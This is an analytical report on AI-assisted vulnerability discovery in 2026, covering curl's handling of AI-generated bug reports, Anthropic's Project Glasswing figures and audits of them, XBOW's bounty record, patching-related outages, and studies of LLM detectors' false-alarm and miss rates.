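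Nearly everything found in these months was minor. curl rates vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and had not published a high one since October 2023. Then, in early October 2026, Stenberg announced that the project would release its next version early to fix a vulnerability rated high. That release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

On 26 October the project changed its rules again. People must now report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub, where anyone can read them before a fix exists, while high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Stenberg called this part of a "survival strategy". He didn't expect it to reduce the work per report, but hoped outsiders would help judge the reports, check the fixes and write the advisories. Over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity, so the change made most of the work public.

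It also gives attackers more time to use a flaw, as Stenberg admitted. That added risk is probably smaller than it would once have been, because different people using AI had been sending curl detailed reports of the same flaws. If several people can find a flaw independently, an attacker with similar tools can find it too, even if the report is secret. This argument is weaker for attackers who would not have looked for the flaw themselves.

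Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. He attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented. Many of the other 67 may never cause a crash that a fuzzer could detect. The AI Cyber Challenge offered little evidence about flaws like these. curl's record suggests that people working with AI tools can find large numbers of them, though the share that the tools miss is unknown.

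### Two scans, and when a bug is a vulnerability

Anthropic's systems scanned curl's code in May and again in November. The two scans show how much a tool's precision depends on what the maintainers count as a valid finding.

The first used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access but never received it, so someone who already had the model ran the scan and sent the project a report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", which the model had confirmed by checking its own findings against the source code. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns programmers about, and the team counted them as false positives.

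The report also listed about 20 bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found very few errors among them. He concluded that the excitement around Mythos had been "primarily marketing", at least judging by its results on curl. The comparison put Mythos at a disadvantage, as he partly acknowledged, because earlier AI tools had already led the project to fix the easier bugs.

Two strong auditors can both miss flaws that a third one finds. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor Codex Security could find anything more in curl. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, six of which quickly became CVEs, all of low severity. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a six-to-zero win for AISLE. That score leaves out what the other two tools had found earlier, which the project had been fixing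 for months.

The second scan came from OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. A curl maintainer applied in late October, and on 5 November the project received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. Each had its own report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. Anthropic's system rated one as medium and 44 as low. The maintainers reduced the medium one to low and accepted four others.

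| | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Vulnerabilities, in curl's judgement | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Documented behaviour or not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Precision, counting only vulnerabilities | 20% | 11% |
| Precision, counting any real fault | 40% | 91% |

If the maintainers had followed the advice in the incorrect finding, they would have replaced correct code with code that contained the vulnerability the report described.

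OSS-Scanner was therefore either 11% or 91% precise. The lower figure better reflects how many urgent security problems the scan found, while the higher one better reflects whether the system understood the code, since 41 of the 45 reports led to something worth fixing. The choice of figure also changes which scan looks better, although five findings are too few to say much about Mythos. OSS-Scanner's main error was calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of its reports, compared with about 43% of the reports that curl received earlier in 2026.

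The 11% also depends on how strict the maintainers were at the time. They had been gradually raising the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, and by November they were classing as plain bugs far-fetched cases that they might have accepted as vulnerabilities a few months before. If two more of the 45 reports had passed under the older standard, the rate would have been 15.6%, the same as for ordinary reports in the spring. A falling confirmation rate can therefore mean worse reports, stricter maintainers or both.

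Whether a bug is a vulnerability is hard to judge because it depends on how people use the program as well as on the code. One of Rogers's reports in 2025 correctly identified a dangerous mistake in an old login feature, but another fault stopped that feature from working, so no attacker could reach the mistake. The maintainers removed the feature and issued no CVE. In other cases an AI tool puts together a sequence of settings that makes curl misbehave but that no real application is likely to use. In April, Stenberg himself confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release and then withdrew it as "just a bug". He thinks AI tools and human reporters are both bad at this judgement.

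Classifying a bug as a vulnerability creates work beyond the fix, because it also needs a CVE and an advisory, and users then have to find out whether they are affected. In 2026 the IT staff of a large US power company asked Stenberg for help because their scanner had flagged an old copy of libcurl on a Windows machine. Another application had installed it, and only that application's makers could safely replace it. curl considered refusing CVEs for all low-severity flaws, but people can appeal to the wider CVE programme, which could then issue the entries itself. The remaining option was to raise the threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability. Stenberg also said the project might leave OSS-Scanner if the findings stayed this trivial, even though most of them were correct.

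### XBOW's record on HackerOne

In 2025 the company XBOW entered an AI system in HackerOne's bounties, where it tested running websites from outside and in general had no access to their source code. The system reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, and Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, reports that it later topped the global one. XBOW then stopped competing for rank. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the time it published these results, which add up to 1,044:

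| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not yet fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" (noted, but no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| Awaiting a decision | 158 |

The figures in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* show that bounty programmes accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had decided on, or 49%. This contradicts XBOW's claim in the same text that the programmes' owners confirmed every submission. The share rises to 72% if it includes duplicates, which usually describe a real flaw that someone else reported first. Many of the "informative" reports also described real behaviour that a programme's rules excluded, such as flaws in another company's software. As at curl, whether a correct observation counted as a vulnerability depended on the owner's rules.

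XBOW also published severity ratings for 885 reports from its most recent 90 days, including 54 critical and 242 high. Those 885 reports are about twice the number accepted over the whole period, so nobody had accepted more than half of them. The headline count of serious vulnerabilities is therefore too high by an unknown amount.

Even so, 49% is far above curl's rate in its worst year. XBOW's system passed each finding to a separate automated check before submission. For a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser, for example, the check opened the page in a real browser to see whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, credits the results to checks like this that do not rely on a language model, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW's security staff also reviewed every report before sending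 it, as HackerOne's rules required, so the record reflects their work as well as the system's.

XBOW also built a scoring system to pick the websites most likely to be worth the effort. curl has had decades of review and is a much harder target than an average company website. One programme removed XBOW because its rules did not allow automatic scanners.

### Paying for discovery when repair is scarce

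Some bounties had rules that should have prevented payment for invented reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne ran with donations from software companies, paid only after a project had confirmed a vulnerability, fixed it and published an advisory. It had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It still stopped accepting submissions on 27 March 2026.

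HackerOne's (2026) stated reason was that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, so a $1,000 award left $200 for the people who had checked the report, written the fix and published it. That split made more sense when finding the flaw was the hard part. Paying only after a fix protected the fund's money but did little to save the maintainers' time, because every report still went to them first and senders faced no penalty for wrong guesses.

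The pause stopped rewards at projects that had no complaint about the arrangement. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, had paid reporters through the fund since 2016 and had no budget to replace that money. According to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the project still handles reports as before and would consider paying again if a sponsor came forward.

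curl's figures suggest that such projects may not lose many reports. The project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in less than 11 months of 2026, nearly all of that time without a bounty, compared with 87 in about seven years of paying for them. Less than two months after the payments stopped, Stenberg noted in his email of 13 March that not one reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. Better tools surely account for most of the rise, so this is no evidence that rewards put people off. It does show that a well-known project can now get plenty of findings for free.

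AISLE and XBOW benefit from vulnerability reports even without a bounty, because they use their vulnerability counts to advertise their products. A CVE is a better advertisement than a bug fix, so such companies have a reason to present a doubtful case as a vulnerability, and ending a bounty does not remove that reason.

Organisations with more money can use payment to steer people towards the reports they want, as Google has done by paying for discovery more selectively. In October 2026 it stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) attributes the change to AI. Within days Google raised some of the Chrome rewards it had cut earlier and quadrupled the base rate for memory-safety flaws. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the new scheme as focused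 on complex memory-safety flaws.

Stenberg would rather have money for repairs, and he has asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers to share the work. The July pause gave companies an extra reason to buy one, because only contract holders could get help with security problems during the pause, but no new customers signed up.

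## Project Glasswing: thousands of findings and what became of them

A shortage of people to check and repair code also limits Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities in important software. The programme started on 7 April 2026 and uses Claude Mythos Preview, the model that scanned curl in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. About 50 organisations had access in the first weeks, and they mostly searched their own code. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count of what happened to the findings.

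Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it is also good at writing exploits, working attacks that use a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted defenders to fix their software before then. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

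### From a candidate to a patch

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produces. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. If it is real and has no fix yet, the project's maintainers get a detailed report. Anthropic sends other candidates to the maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

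The maintainers then have to write and release a fix. For reports sent in 2026, they normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. If they release a patch sooner, Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after the patch to give users time to install it.

Until then, a public ledger identifies each finding only by a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the details have not changed. The hash shows that Anthropic had recorded the finding by the time the hash appeared, but not that the finding was correct.

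In Anthropic's figures, a false positive is a finding that the reviewers judged not to be real. The valid findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers will not fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The resulting rate is the share of findings that the reviewers judged to be real. Maintainers may confirm a much smaller share, as curl's did with the OSS-Scanner reports.

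### The May figures and the projection

By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidates in open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75 and published advisories for 65 of those. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. The 530 included 175 that Anthropic had sent without review, so their ratings came from the model alone.

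Anthropic projected that its existing candidates would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. It got this number by applying the reviewers' confirmation rate to all the candidates that the model had rated high or critical:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

Reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of these. The other 2,779 or so are an estimate for the 4,450 candidates that nobody had reviewed, and it holds only if those candidates resemble the reviewed ones. If the reviewers had started with the clearest cases, the rest would be confirmed less often. At half the confirmation rate, the total would fall to about 2,480. Anthropic says it prioritises critical and high findings, but it does not say that it chooses among them at random.

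The 90.6% figure is also weak evidence about the 16,817 candidates the model rated medium or low, because the firms had reviewed only about 150 of them.

### The ledger in November

The latest public ledger from Anthropic (2026) gives totals for all severities on 2 November. The table below also uses the May totals for all severities, so that the two dates are comparable. Anthropic published the May totals on its original dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) passed on those for reports and patches to a security mailing list the next day, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

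| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of reports) | 629 (12% of reports) |

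Between the two dates the firms reviewed 4,476 more findings and judged 4,283 of them (95.7%) to be real. If they had already reviewed the clearest cases by May, the share judged real should have fallen, but it rose. This is good evidence that most of the candidates are real faults, but it doesn't test the May backlog alone, because the ledger also counts findings from other Claude models and many that Anthropic's systems discovered later.

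Severity is harder to settle. The ledger has severity ratings from both the model and the firms for 1,868 findings. The model rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms agreed on 1,373 of those (96%). In May, the equivalent share of valid findings was only 69% (1,094 of 1,587).

The model may have become better at rating severity, but how Anthropic selects findings for the ledger could also explain much of the rise. The comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic puts serious ones first, so findings that the firms downgraded are less likely to appear. The 96% figure therefore doesn't justify revising the projection of 3,900 upwards.

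In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much to do. The first reason mostly no longer applies, because by November all 1,596 reports in the May total were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, since Anthropic has found duplicates among its reports and may have missed some unannounced fixes.

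### Firefox 150

The partners' own results are larger but harder to check. Anthropic reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities in a month, but gave no breakdown by stage like the one for open-source projects. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

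Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published much more detail. Its earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4, which only read the code, had produced too many false positives to be practical. After Anthropic sent it a batch of real bugs in February 2026, Mozilla built its own AI auditor on top of its existing fuzzing equipment. The system tells a model that a particular file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. Mozilla runs many copies in parallel, then removes duplicate reports and triages the rest.

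Mozilla first ran this system with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. In April it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, though nobody has necessarily shown how to attack a user with it. Mozilla usually bases the rating on the type of crash, such as when the program uses memory it has already released, and assumes that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort. Its engineers generally don't test this by writing an exploit, because they would rather spend the time on repairs and might wrongly dismiss a dangerous bug if their attempt failed.

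An attacker usually needs more than one high-rated bug to take over Firefox, because the browser handles web pages in a sandbox with limited access to the rest of the computer. One bug typically gives the attacker control inside the sandbox, and another lets them out. In some of Mozilla's tests, the model could alter the sandboxed part of Firefox to imitate an attacker who had already gained control there. These tests found real weaknesses in the sandbox, but not complete attacks.

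Mozilla gives no figure for false positives, but Brian Grinstead, one of its engineers, described the results as having "almost no false positives", as quoted by the security company NeuralTrust. Mozilla says that requiring a working test removed "unreproducible speculation". The AI Cyber Challenge used the same kind of filter.

Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. One, which fuzzers had missed for years, could be triggered only by a table with more than 65,535 rows. Researchers had earlier escaped the sandbox by altering certain shared objects in the browser's code, and Mozilla had responded by locking those objects instead of fixing each case separately. According to the logs, the model tried this route many times but never succeeded.

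Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities for Firefox 150 as it had for Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits its own improved methods as well as better models, so the new model doesn't account for the whole increase. In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla found another 111 itself, about a third of them with older techniques such as fuzzing.

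### How much better Mythos Preview was

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the belief that the model was better than others at finding vulnerabilities "just not true" and blamed journalists for repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He also objected that outsiders had to trust Anthropic because it would not release the details.

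Anthropic withheld them because attackers could use the details before maintainers had released a fix. This is normal practice in security research, but it left outsiders unable to check most of the results. As one of Schneier's readers pointed out, it also left Schneier unable to show that the claim about Mythos was false.

Some of the evidence has since become public. In May, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic stopped requiring partners to keep their findings inside the programme. By November, the ledger listed dozens of published vulnerabilities. One was a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. It let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. These records show that the model and related models found serious vulnerabilities, but not whether another model would have found them.

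Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found the largest improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

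The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. Epoch AI counted high and critical CVEs from 21 prominent organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them on the same code at the same scale.

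Epoch AI also cites two pieces of evidence that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. First, Mythos's scan of curl, which other AI tools had already searched, produced only modest results. Second, AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a whole codebase.

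One of Anthropic's own tests comes closest to a direct test. It requires a model to find a flaw in a program and then make the program crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time, and Opus 4.8, a public model, succeeded 61.5% of the time. That is a useful improvement, but this test could not show a tenfold gain because the weaker model already passes most of the time.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding vulnerabilities was probably that it produced fewer false positives and was better at identifying which findings mattered. This fits its strength in exploitation, since a model that can make a program misbehave can test whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Fewer false positives also save reviewers' time, which Glasswing needs more than another thousand candidates. Schneier was therefore right to question the headline numbers, but his flat denial went further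 than the evidence supports.

### VulnCheck's audit

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has compared Anthropic's claims with public records since the programme began. In April, it found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited to Glasswing. That count came very early in the programme, and CVEs can badly understate the number of bugs. For Firefox 150, for example, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs, including those from Mythos, under three CVEs.

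In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that the ledger listed only 27 fixed vulnerabilities, although Anthropic claimed 88 advisories on its dashboard. Anthropic had not published ten findings that were past the 90-day limit, and the ledger hadn't changed since its launch nearly three weeks before.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a second audit about five months into the programme, Garrity (2026) found that the ledger listed 202 fixed findings, while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity also counted 245 withdrawn findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed, and questioned whether Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%, could be right.

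Under its rules for the ledger, Anthropic normally withholds a finding's details for some weeks after a patch, which may explain part of the gap between 202 and 421. Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding is false, but also if the finding repeats a known issue or if an edit to the details gives it a new hash. The 245 withdrawals are therefore weak evidence against the true-positive rate.

However, Garrity was partly right to suspect that the totals were unreliable, because they overstated the number of separate vulnerabilities that maintainers had received. Anthropic disclosed in its November update that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. After it removed these and some withdrawn findings, the total number of reports fell below the October figure.

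Among the audited findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of the model's high and critical ratings, far below the outside firms' 96%. As at curl, maintainers apply their own rules, which the model doesn't have. Garrity suspects that better instructions from a specialist would help, and criticises Anthropic for not publishing the measurements behind each rating.

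The audit didn't test any earlier models, so Epoch AI could still be right that Mythos judges severity better than they do. But Mythos's ratings are a poor guide to what a project's maintainers will consider urgent, which is a problem when they have time for only a few fixes and need to know which to do first.

### Review and repair as the limit

From late May to early November, Anthropic's count of candidates grew by about 91 a day. The outside firms reviewed about 27 a day, and the number of patches rose by about three a day. As a result, the number of candidates neither reviewed nor sent to maintainers grew from about 20,000 to about 28,400.

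In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to report all its candidates at its early pace. At the average pace since then, after subtracting duplicates, the candidates still unreported in November would take more than four years to report. Anthropic will never report all of them, since some are wrong and others are duplicates, but the queue is growing faster than people can clear it.

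Anthropic can search hundreds of projects at once by paying for more computing, but it cannot add reviewers or maintainers so easily. A good patch requires someone who understands what the code is supposed to do and what a change might break. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 were probably duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has yet to report many real ones because it lacks the capacity.

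Waiting is risky because other people may find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Whoever else found these flaws evidently helped to fix them, but an attacker would have kept them secret.

Maintainers would struggle to patch bugs much faster. Several told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic reported that high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but in May that average could only include bugs that maintainers had already patched. It left out the unpatched bugs, which were the great majority of those Anthropic had reported.

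Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds the flaws also owns the code. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others triaged the bugs, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a less capable model than Mythos. Anthropic says this was mainly because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside.

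Anthropic has also tried to help with repairs. It supports a project at the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers process reports, and it includes a suggested patch with its own reports when its tools can produce one. Many partners also use Mythos to write patches. This should save some work, but the AI Cyber Challenge showed why maintainers still have to review each patch.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the time maintainers have before disclosure from 90 days to 30 days for high and critical vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers with similar tools are likely to find the same flaws soon. But in November, maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of the 5,087 reports, or 29%. If they respond no faster in 2027, Anthropic will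 have to make exceptions or publish details of vulnerabilities that have no fix.

The policy allows maintainers who are making progress to ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic promises to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project large numbers of findings. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. A coordinator may help reach a maintainer who has missed an email, but doesn't give an overworked one more time.

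### The cost of patching in a hurry

A patch protects users only after they install it, and installing it can break their systems. In May, Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing and installing patches, because attackers were getting faster too. A series of outages in November 2026 showed why many organisations prefer to test first, although little evidence links those outages to AI.

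*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes failures within a week at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It said AI had not caused the outage, but did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

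Only the NSA's outage has been directly linked to AI-driven patching, and the sourcing for that link is indirect. The agency said that an internal network had gone down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that organisations had rushed to install fixes after an October alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that some systems did "not come back up". AI had helped to find the PHP vulnerabilities, but nothing connects them to Glasswing, and Clayton's remark is a brief statement by an official rather than a technical investigation.

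The general risk that patches will cause outages is easier to establish than the cause of any one outage. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security as saying that organisations often install emergency patches within hours, without full testing. These patches can change parts of a system that everything else depends on. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. Even if each patch were as safe as before, installing so many more of them would probably cause more failures.

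Organisations could reduce this risk by rushing only the patches that matter most. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 CVEs in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Installing those fixes immediately and testing the others normally would avoid most emergency changes. But a vulnerability joins that list only after somebody notices an attack that exploits it. Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that work before a patch is ready, such as multi-factor authentication and detailed logging.

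## Controlled studies of false alarms and missed vulnerabilities

Outside reviewers judged 90.6% of the serious Glasswing findings they had checked by May to be real, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the model missed. Researchers can estimate the rates of false alarms and missed vulnerabilities by running AI auditors on code whose flaws they already know. The 2026 studies that did this got very different results, partly because they tested different tools and partly because they chose the code and counted the findings differently.

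### Coding agents against traditional tools

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on whole projects. Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Five were research tools that use a language model within a fixed procedure, and four were traditional analysers such as CodeQL.

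The researchers first ran the tools on C, C++ and Java code with 265 known vulnerabilities from eight categories, such as memory leaks and command injection. A tool got credit if it reported the vulnerable location. They then ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects and modules, including parts of Linux. This second test could measure false reports but not recall. The table combines the results for all languages.

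| | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on 265 known vulnerabilities | 62% | 72% | 14% |
| Precision on the same code | 46% | 31% | 3% |
| Reports on 24 current projects | 44 | 131 | 6,874 |
| Sampled reports judged false | 9 of 44 (20%) | 103 of 131 (79%) | 704 of 829 (85%) |
| Average model cost per project | $5.38 | $9.67 | None |

The precision figures are probably too low, because a report of a real flaw that was not on the list counted as false.

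Most of the research tools did worse than the coding agents, even when they used the same model. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit found only two of the 110 known C and C++ flaws. With an older model, it cost an average of $173 per current project, and $1,248 for the most expensive one. INFERROI, which looks only for resources that a Java program fails to release, did better, finding 33 of 50.

The coding agents often missed flaws that involved a project's own functions. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent identified the function that reserved memory, so neither detected that the program failed to release that memory. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, Claude Code's recall on memory leaks rose from 80% to 96%, and CodeQL's from 6% to 56%. Maintainers who know their code could provide much of this information.

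False reports often came from reading too little of the surrounding code. Claude Code reported a memory leak in Linux because one function returned without releasing some memory, but its caller released the memory afterwards.

### When a model labels the reports

The researchers sampled 6,442 reports from the 24 current projects, too many to check by hand. They had Codex read each report and the project's code and decide whether the vulnerability was real. It labelled 5,896 reports (91.5%) false. The researchers then checked 621 labels themselves and found 94% correct, from which they estimate that 98% of the labels in the whole sample are correct.

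With a 2% labeling error rate, between about 90% and 93% of the sampled reports would still be false even if every error went in the same direction. However, this overall rate mostly reflects the noisiest tools. One research tool running GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the false reports, while Codex produced nine.

The comparison between Codex and Claude Code needs more caution because Codex was judging its own reports. A model that misreads some code when it writes a report may misread it again when it checks the report. The manual check should have caught most such mistakes. For each tool on each project, the researchers checked up to five "true" and five "false" labels. Codex made only 44 reports, so this should have covered all of them.

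Codex's false-report rate is uncertain because the sample contains only 44 reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 35%, well below Claude Code's rate of 79%. At the study's prices, Codex cost about $3.70 for each report judged real, and Claude Code cost about $8.30.

The labels also came from reading the code, so they are weaker evidence than a working demonstration or a maintainer's decision. Codex's 20% might be much worse if judged by a project like curl, which classed most of OSS-Scanner's correct reports as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

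### Filtering another tool's alarms

A model can also check the alarms from a traditional tool, which is a narrower task than searching a whole project. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat, each running in three agent frameworks. The main test used 2,740 small Java programs from the OWASP Benchmark, of which 1,415 contained a planted vulnerability and 1,325 were safe.

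Four traditional tools together raised alarms on 98.3% of the safe programs. The best combination of model and framework, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, reduced this to 6.3% for about 15 cents per program. But the same agent also dismissed 314 (22%) of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it finished checking.

The agent dismissed only 1% of the SQL injection flaws, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws. For SQL injection, it could trace a visitor's text through the code to a database command. Weak cryptography requires a judgement about how much strength is enough, and the agent sometimes treated these alarms as mere advice. A project might reasonably let such an agent hide alarms about SQL injection, but a person should still see the ones about cryptography.

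Xiong and Zhang also sampled 50 CodeQL alarms from real Java projects, and one of them labelled nearly all the alarms by hand. GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework recognised 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest rate in this test. The published percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities it judged, so it would be dangerous to use for filtering alarms. DeepSeek Chat in the same framework dismissed no real vulnerabilities but recognised only 39% of the false alarms.

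The agent did much better on 50 alarms from five C and C++ projects. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 true ones. The same model recognised only eight of the false alarms when it had a single prompt and could not explore the project. It did no better when the researchers gave it the files the agent had opened, so the benefit came from following up leads, not just from having more code to read. However, some of the alarms concerned issues such as unused variables, so a "true" alarm was not necessarily a vulnerability.

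### Small models as replacements

Some projects might prefer a model that runs on their own computers, because it costs nothing per use and keeps the code private. Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, tested three small open models, gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5, on a gaming laptop. A simple program prompted each model to list the security problems in three Python projects, one file at a time.

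The researchers compared the answers with 41 medium- and high-severity findings from Bandit, a traditional analyser for Python. No model's recall exceeded 25% on any project, and the best recall on Fail2ban, the source of 37 of the findings, was 3%. False-positive rates ranged from 14% to 89% in the detailed results, but from 49% to 90% in the discussion. The models often invented line numbers or filenames. Their scans took one to four hours each, while Bandit took less than a minute.

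These recall figures measure agreement with Bandit, not how many real vulnerabilities a model found. A model got no credit for finding a flaw that Bandit had missed, and its recall fell if it correctly ignored one of Bandit's false alarms. But the invented locations are a serious problem whichever reference is used, because somebody has to look for code that isn't there.

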